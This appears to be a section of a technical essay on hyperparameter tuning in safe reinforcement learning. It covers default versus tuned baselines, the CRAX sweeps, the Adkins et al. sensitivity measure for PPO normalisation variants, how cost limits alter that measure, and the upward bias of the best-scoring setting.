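The simplest argument for using default settings is that tuning takes many more runs. Testing nine methods on 46 tasks with three seeds takes 1,242 runs, and trying 30 settings for every method on every task would take about 37,000. Defaults also prevent researchers from tuning their own method more than the baselines, and they show how a method performs for a user who installs the library and leaves the settings unchanged. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still follows this practice and runs PPO-Lagrangian at its standard settings with ten seeds.

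But giving every method the same settings doesn't treat them equally, because default settings favour the methods and tasks they were chosen for. In the OmniSafe paper, Ji and colleagues compare their library, which uses one group of settings for every task, with Stable-Baselines3, which uses settings tailored to each task. On Swimmer, PPO, TRPO and TD3 each get about two and a half times as much return in Stable-Baselines3. But on Ant and Hopper, PPO gets more than twice as much in OmniSafe. The two libraries also differ in their code, so we can't attribute these gaps to the settings alone, but the gaps are larger than many that tables present as differences between methods.

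A table of results at default settings shows how particular implementations perform at those settings. A table with tuned baselines can show what the methods are able to achieve if each one got a similar hyperparameter search, but it gives little evidence of how they perform for a user who doesn't tune them.

### A benchmark with a stated tuning budget

*CRAX* explains its tuning unusually clearly. Its main results use ten seeds and report 95% confidence intervals across seeds. Each final policy's episodes are averaged before the intervals are computed, so the intervals measure variation between runs. Its sweeps change one hyperparameter at a time and test each setting with three seeds on each of three tasks. The published sweep tables cover 65 settings, for a total of 585 runs. That many runs are practical because the simulator runs on a graphics processor and is up to 200 times as fast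 as comparable older benchmarks.

The most striking result concerns PPO's clip, a hyperparameter that limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. The clip is part of the learning algorithm and unrelated to safety, and its default of 0.3 came from settings for unconstrained locomotion. The table shows returns on Point Push, where the robot pushes a block to a goal, with costs in brackets.

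| Method | Clip 0.3 (default) | Clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 (24.6) | 81.2 (24.9) |
| PPO with PID | 31.4 (25.2) | 81.4 (25.1) |
| P3O | 34.0 (25.3) | 82.1 (25.9) |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 (24.2) | has no clip |

At the default settings, FOCOPS has twice the return of PPO-Lagrangian. After one hyperparameter is changed, PPO-Lagrangian has a much higher return than FOCOPS and stays within the limit. In a second sweep, lowering FOCOPS's temperature from the inherited 1.5 to 0.5 raised its return from 52.8 to 71.2. This is still below the tuned PPO-Lagrangian's 81.2, even though these FOCOPS agents trained for 500 million steps instead of 300 million.

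The sweep tables use only three seeds and have no ± figures. In a separate test with up to 20 seeds, *CRAX* found that the half-width of the 95% interval averaged about 40% of the mean at three seeds and 22% at five. On Point Push, the results of three runs were so close by chance that their interval was narrower than the one from 20. The paper also reports PPO-Lagrangian at the default setting three times, and the returns of 25.3, 32.1 and 26.6 give another rough measure of noise. A return of 81.2 is far outside that range. The effect of the PID update's proportional gain is less clear, with returns of 37.4, 20.8 and 30.1 at gains of 1, 10 and 30.

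Despite these findings, *CRAX* keeps the default settings in its headline comparison. FOCOPS wins the easiest level of Point Push with a return of 64.3, against 26.6 for PPO-Lagrangian. The appendix suggests that the clip caused most of this gap, but a reader who stops at the main table would conclude that FOCOPS handles the task much better.

### Fresh seeds after the search

Tuning also introduces a bias, because the best score in a search is partly luck. If all the settings in a search were equally good, the highest measured mean would on average be about two standard errors above the true value with 30 settings, and about 0.8 standard errors above it with three. A method with a larger search would therefore look better even if none of its settings improved performance, unless the researchers retrained the chosen setting with new seeds and reported those scores.

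*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with expert guidance, tunes each method thoroughly, using 30 trials with 20 seeds per trial. The new method gets no extra trials, even though it has two extra hyperparameters. The final evaluation trains 100 new runs at the best setting, or 50 on the task that uses the most memory. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) uses less compute by choosing settings on three development seeds, freezing them, and reporting results from five other seeds.

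The first procedure scores each trial by return alone, and a safe reinforcement learning study would need to change that part. On Point Push, scoring this way would select P3O with a clip of 0.1, which has the highest return in the table and a cost of 25.9. The search should instead rank only the settings within the cost limit, and runs on the new seeds should measure cost as well as return.

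## Measuring sensitivity across many tasks: the PPO normalisation study

Tuning a method separately on every task shows what it can achieve, but not how much of its score depends on that per-task tuning. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) proposed a numerical measure of this dependence in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*. They studied only return, on tasks without a cost limit, but their work is relevant to safe reinforcement learning because most sweeps in that field leave readers to judge sensitivity by eye.

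### The gap between two ways of tuning

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so Adkins and colleagues first convert them to scores. For each task, they pool the results of all algorithms and settings and find the 5th and 95th percentiles. The score of a setting is then:

score = (average return − 5th percentile) / (95th percentile − 5th percentile)

If the percentiles are 100 and 2,100, a setting with an average return of 1,600 scores 0.75. Some scores fall below 0 or above 1 because a tenth of the results lie outside the two percentiles. Using the minimum and maximum instead would let one extreme result stretch the scale.

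The sensitivity of an algorithm is the mean score when each task gets its own best setting, minus the mean score of the best single setting for all tasks. An invented example has three settings and two tasks:

| Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

Tuning each task separately means picking A for task 1 and C for task 2, which gives a mean of 0.9. The best single setting for both tasks is B, with a mean of 0.7. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

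Sensitivity here differs from the everyday meaning of the word because it doesn't account for how hard a good setting is to find. An algorithm that scores 0.9 on both tasks at one setting and 0 at every other has a sensitivity of zero, since that one setting works for both tasks.

### Seven versions of PPO

Adkins and colleagues tested plain PPO and six variants that each add one form of normalisation. Normalisation rescales the numbers used in training. Many researchers expected it to make PPO easier to tune, since the same learning rate might then suit tasks with large rewards and tasks with small ones.

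Two variants rescale the agent's observations, and three rescale the advantages. The sixth rescales the targets of the value network, which learns to predict future return. It uses the symlog function, sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1), which compresses large numbers, so a target of 10 becomes 2.4 and a target of 1,000 becomes 6.9.

The study varied four hyperparameters: the learning rates of the policy and value networks, an entropy coefficient that sets the reward for random behaviour, and a trace parameter that controls how much weight training gives to rewards further ahead. (The trace parameter is usually written λ, but it is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier.) With five values of each, the full grid has 5⁴ = 625 settings.

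The tasks were Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d in Brax, a simulator that runs on graphics processors. Each setting got 200 runs of three million steps, so the study took 7 × 5 × 625 × 200 = 4.375 million runs. The score is based on the average return over all of training, so both fast learning and a good final policy raise it.

Adkins and colleagues dropped any setting at which more than 10% of an algorithm's runs diverged. For the remaining settings, they averaged only the runs that didn't diverge, so some averages cover fewer than 200 runs. A setting at which 8% of runs diverge could therefore still come out best. That may be acceptable in a study of average return, but an engineer who plans to train one agent would want to know how often runs diverge.

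### Higher scores with higher sensitivity

Adkins and colleagues plot each variant on a "performance-sensitivity plane". The horizontal axis shows sensitivity, and the vertical axis shows the score when hyperparameters are tuned separately for each task. Plain PPO is the reference point, and a diagonal line with slope 1 runs through it.

All points on the diagonal have the same score for the best common setting, which is the separately tuned score minus sensitivity. A variant above the diagonal therefore beats plain PPO for someone who uses one setting on all tasks, and a variant below it does worse. The last column of the table follows from this.

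| Normalisation | Separately tuned score | Sensitivity | Best common setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages, within each small batch | higher | higher, but by less | better |
| Advantages, by percentiles of return | higher | higher, and by more | worse |
| Advantages, by percentiles with a lower bound | higher | higher, and by more | worse |
| Value targets, symlog | lower | perhaps slightly higher | worse |
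| Observations, two versions | little change | perhaps slightly lower | unclear |

All three forms of advantage normalisation raised both performance and sensitivity, and no variant clearly raised performance while lowering sensitivity. With separate tuning for each task, the two percentile methods would rank above plain PPO, but a user who needs one setting for all five tasks would do better without them.

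An appendix lists what appears to be the best setting for each variant on each task, with its average return. Normalising advantages within each batch raised the return from 33.4 to 41.1 on Swimmer and from 761 to 825 on Walker2d. It made almost no difference on Hopper and lowered the return slightly on Ant. Symlog targets cut the return on Ant from 39.0 to 8.6. Adkins and colleagues suggest that the size of rewards may vary too little across the five tasks for symlog to help. But plain PPO's tuned returns already range from 33 on Swimmer to 2,312 on HalfCheetah, so I would not expect a wider range to help.

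The numbers depend on the choice of tasks. Adding easy tasks on which every setting does well would make any algorithm look less sensitive. When Adkins and colleagues left out each of the five tasks in turn, the variants mostly stayed in the same region relative to PPO. That is reassuring, but it is little evidence about tasks unlike these.

### How many hyperparameters need tuning

Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one needs a single hyperparameter tuned for each task and the other needs ten. Effective hyperparameter dimensionality distinguishes them by counting the fewest hyperparameters that a user has to tune per task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score, with the others fixed at their values in the best common setting.

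Here is another invented example, with two hyperparameters:

| Learning rate | Entropy coefficient | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| low | high | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| high | low | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| high | high | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Tuning both hyperparameters on each task gives a mean of 0.90, so the threshold is 0.855. The best common setting, in the first row, has a low learning rate. Keeping that learning rate and tuning only the entropy coefficient gives 0.86 and 0.88, a mean of 0.87, which is above the threshold. Tuning only the learning rate gives 0.90 and 0.70, a mean of 0.80, which falls short. The effective dimensionality is therefore 1.

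In the PPO study, scaling advantages by percentiles increased the number of hyperparameters that needed tuning. The percentile version with a lower bound scored higher than the plain percentile version when only a few hyperparameters were tuned, although the two lie in the same region of the plane. The most useful hyperparameter to tune was the trace parameter for plain PPO and the value network's learning rate for both percentile versions.

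Knowing that two hyperparameters matter doesn't tell a user which two will matter on a new task. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that one or two hyperparameters dominated on each task, but not always the same ones. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports the same pattern at a larger scale. For a method called ACT, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the action horizon mattered more on several tasks, including one in a simulated kitchen. (The "effective number of hyperparameters" in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) is a different quantity, which describes the shape of the loss near its optimum.)

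### Later uses and objections

In *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) had already proposed comparing algorithms by how well they do with one setting on all tasks, which is the second half of the sensitivity measure. Outside reinforcement learning, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) compares separate tuning with one universal setting on nine machine learning workloads.

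In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to variants of SAC on 14 tasks, but objected that it favours weak methods. If scores can't be negative, a method with a tuned score of 0.1 can't have a sensitivity above 0.1, however badly its settings transfer. They therefore divided sensitivity by the tuned score, which changes the 0.2 in the first example to 0.22. On seven tasks with continuous actions, this normalised sensitivity was 0.138 for their best variant, 0.175 for standard SAC and 0.379 for PPO. The search ranges were centred on a setting tuned for SAC, which may have put PPO at a disadvantage.

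Kleuker and colleagues also report a transfer score. They choose the best setting on all tasks but one, test it on the task left out, and average over all such splits. In the first example, tuning on task 1 selects A, which scores 0.3 on task 2, and tuning on task 2 selects C, which scores 0.2 on task 1. The transfer score is only 0.25, because tuning on either task alone does not select B. This test seems closer to what a user with a new task faces. Their best SAC variant kept about 75% of its tuned score under it, while PPO lost more than half.

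*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) uses a measure closer to the everyday meaning of sensitivity. It calculates how much the best and worst hyperparameter settings each improve on a reference return, then divides the worst setting's improvement by the best's. For PPO, this ratio was 0.54 on LunarLander and 0.92 on Acrobot. For a new method based on comparisons, it was 0.89 and 0.74, so PPO was the more sensitive of the two on LunarLander but the less sensitive on Acrobot.

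Such reversals are one reason *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) advises against aggregate results altogether. It cites the PPO study as evidence that hyperparameters undermine rankings. The sensitivity measure is also an average over tasks, so the same objection applies to it. Reporting the score of the best common setting on each task would resolve most of this objection.

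### What changes with a cost limit

The measure selects settings by return, so it can select settings that violate the constraint. For example, *CRAX* swept the budget discount, a hyperparameter of PPOSauté, a method in which the agent observes how much of its cost budget remains. Of the three values tested, 0.95 had the highest return on all three tasks, at costs between 84 and 102 against a limit of 25. Because the same value had the highest return on every task, the measured sensitivity to this hyperparameter would be zero, which would wrongly suggest that the method needs no tuning.

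An obvious fix is to allow only feasible settings. Suppose setting B in the first example exceeds the cost limit on task 1. This illustration does not use a published measure.

| Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean | Feasible on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | yes |
| B | 0.7, over the limit | 0.7 | 0.70 | no |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | yes |

Separate tuning still gives 0.9, but the best common feasible setting is now A, with 0.6. The gap grows from 0.2 to 0.3.

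Violations can also narrow the gap. If A exceeds the limit on task 1 and B is feasible on both tasks, separate tuning gives only (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8, and the gap shrinks to 0.1. The method looks less sensitive because one of its good settings can't be used on task 1. The gap should therefore be reported with the separately tuned score, as on the performance-sensitivity plane.

There may also be no common feasible setting. *CRAX* gives these mean costs for PPO-Lagrangian at three multiplier learning rates, with three seeds per setting:

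| Multiplier learning rate | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.5 | 25.2 | 24.0 |
| 10 | 24.9 | 25.1 | 22.3 |
| 30 | 25.0 | 24.9 | 28.3 |

No rate keeps all three costs within 25, so the modified measure is undefined. Applying the limit strictly can also lead to a bad choice. Someone who tuned on the first two tasks would have to pick 30, the only rate within the limit on both, and would get a cost of 28.3 on Reacher Reach. The other two rates miss the limit by 0.1 and 0.2, which is probably noise. A tolerance of 5% would admit both of those rates and exclude 30.

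The sweep of general training hyperparameters in the same benchmark does allow the calculation. Dividing each return by the best feasible return on its task gives a rough score. For PPO-Lagrangian, a clip of 0.1 is feasible on all three tasks and has a mean score of 0.98, so the gap is about 0.02. FOCOPS also has a gap of about 0.02, at its default setting.

By this measure the two methods are equally easy to tune, which seems inconsistent with the rest of the table. On Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian's return ranges from 4.7 to 81.2, while FOCOPS's ranges from 29.3 to 53.5. PPO-Lagrangian's default setting has a mean score of only 0.52. Another setting works on all three tasks, but a user has to find it, whereas a FOCOPS user can start with the defaults. The sweeps changed one hyperparameter at a time, so a full grid might give larger gaps.

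Some recent work puts feasibility first when choosing settings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against selecting by reward alone in safe reinforcement learning and includes cost and the cost limit in its selection score. For a method with a safety filter, *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) considers only settings whose expected violation averages at most 0.02 per step. It ranks those settings, tests the best three on separate validation environments, and fixes the choice before the final test.

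### What a good sensitivity curve needs

A sensitivity curve plots performance against the values of one hyperparameter. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends a range wide enough for performance to decline on both sides of the best value. If the best value tested is at the end of the range, there may be a better one outside it. If performance changes sharply between neighbouring values, the sweep needs more values in between, because a coarse grid can make an algorithm look more sensitive than it is.

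The FOCOPS temperature sweep meets the first condition, since average return rises and then falls. The clip sweep in *CRAX* doesn't, because PPO-Lagrangian did best on all three tasks at 0.1, the lowest value tested. Even the PPO normalisation study has this problem. The setting listed for plain PPO on Hopper has the highest trace parameter in the grid and the lowest entropy coefficient and policy learning rate.

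Testing a wider range of settings could raise or lower the sensitivity figure. In the first example, adding a setting that scores 0.85 on both tasks would cut the gap from 0.2 to 0.05. Adding one that scores 1.2 on task 1 and 0 on task 2 would instead raise it to 0.35.

Cost curves need a different check, because a working Lagrange multiplier keeps cost level across hyperparameter values. The sweep should extend to values at which the method starts to exceed the cost limit. Otherwise, a flat curve may only mean that the sweep was too narrow.

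Every point on the curve also needs enough runs to estimate its mean, and sweeps with too few can be misleading. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, an early sweep with three seeds suggested that the new method was the least sensitive. The paper withdrew this claim after a preregistered test with ten seeds didn't support it.

### Why the best setting looks better than it is

Suppose two settings both have a true average return of 20, and that noise makes each measured mean come out at 18 or 22 with equal probability. The better of the two is 18 only if both are 18, which happens a quarter of the time. On average, the better result is therefore

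¼ × 18 + ¾ × 22 = 21

With five such settings, the average best result is 21.9, but new runs of the chosen setting would still average 20.

Selecting on cost has the same effect. Suppose 20 settings all have an expected cost of 26, one above the limit, and each measured mean has a standard error of 2. Each setting has a 31% chance of measuring below the limit, so about six of them will. Their measured costs will average about 23.7, and a researcher who picks the one with the highest return will report it as safe. Its expected cost on new seeds is still 26. Something similar happened to some of the selected FOCOPS agents. The retest needs more runs than each setting had in the search, because with the same number the selected setting would again have a 31% chance of passing.

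This bias also inflates the sensitivity measure. Suppose all 625 settings are equally good on all five tasks, so that the true sensitivity is zero, and the scores of single runs have an SD of 0.2. The best of 625 measured means is about 3.1 standard errors too high on each task. The best average over five tasks is only about 1.4 standard errors too high, because averaging cancels some of the noise. The difference of 1.7 standard errors appears as sensitivity. This difference is 0.02 with 200 runs per setting but 0.20 with three, as large as the gap in the first example. Few safe reinforcement learning studies could do enough runs to use the measure on a grid of this size.

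Eimer and colleagues recommend using new seeds for the final evaluation because the hyperparameters that look best can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tunes with four seeds, then trains with the chosen setting on ten new ones.

Running the chosen setting on new seeds gives a fair estimate of its performance, but doesn't show whether another setting would have done better. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* points out that a narrow interval from 100 new runs doesn't measure the uncertainty in the choice of setting. In simulated experiments, *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) evaluated each chosen setting with 250 seeds. Its conclusions still varied more when it used three seeds to choose the settings than when it used 100.

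*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a way to measure that uncertainty with less computation. A program resamples the existing runs at every setting, picks the setting with the highest mean, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting best scores shows how much the best score depends on the particular runs. Resampling doesn't remove the upward bias, though, because the average of the resampled best scores can't be lower than the best mean in the original data. The chosen setting therefore still needs new runs.
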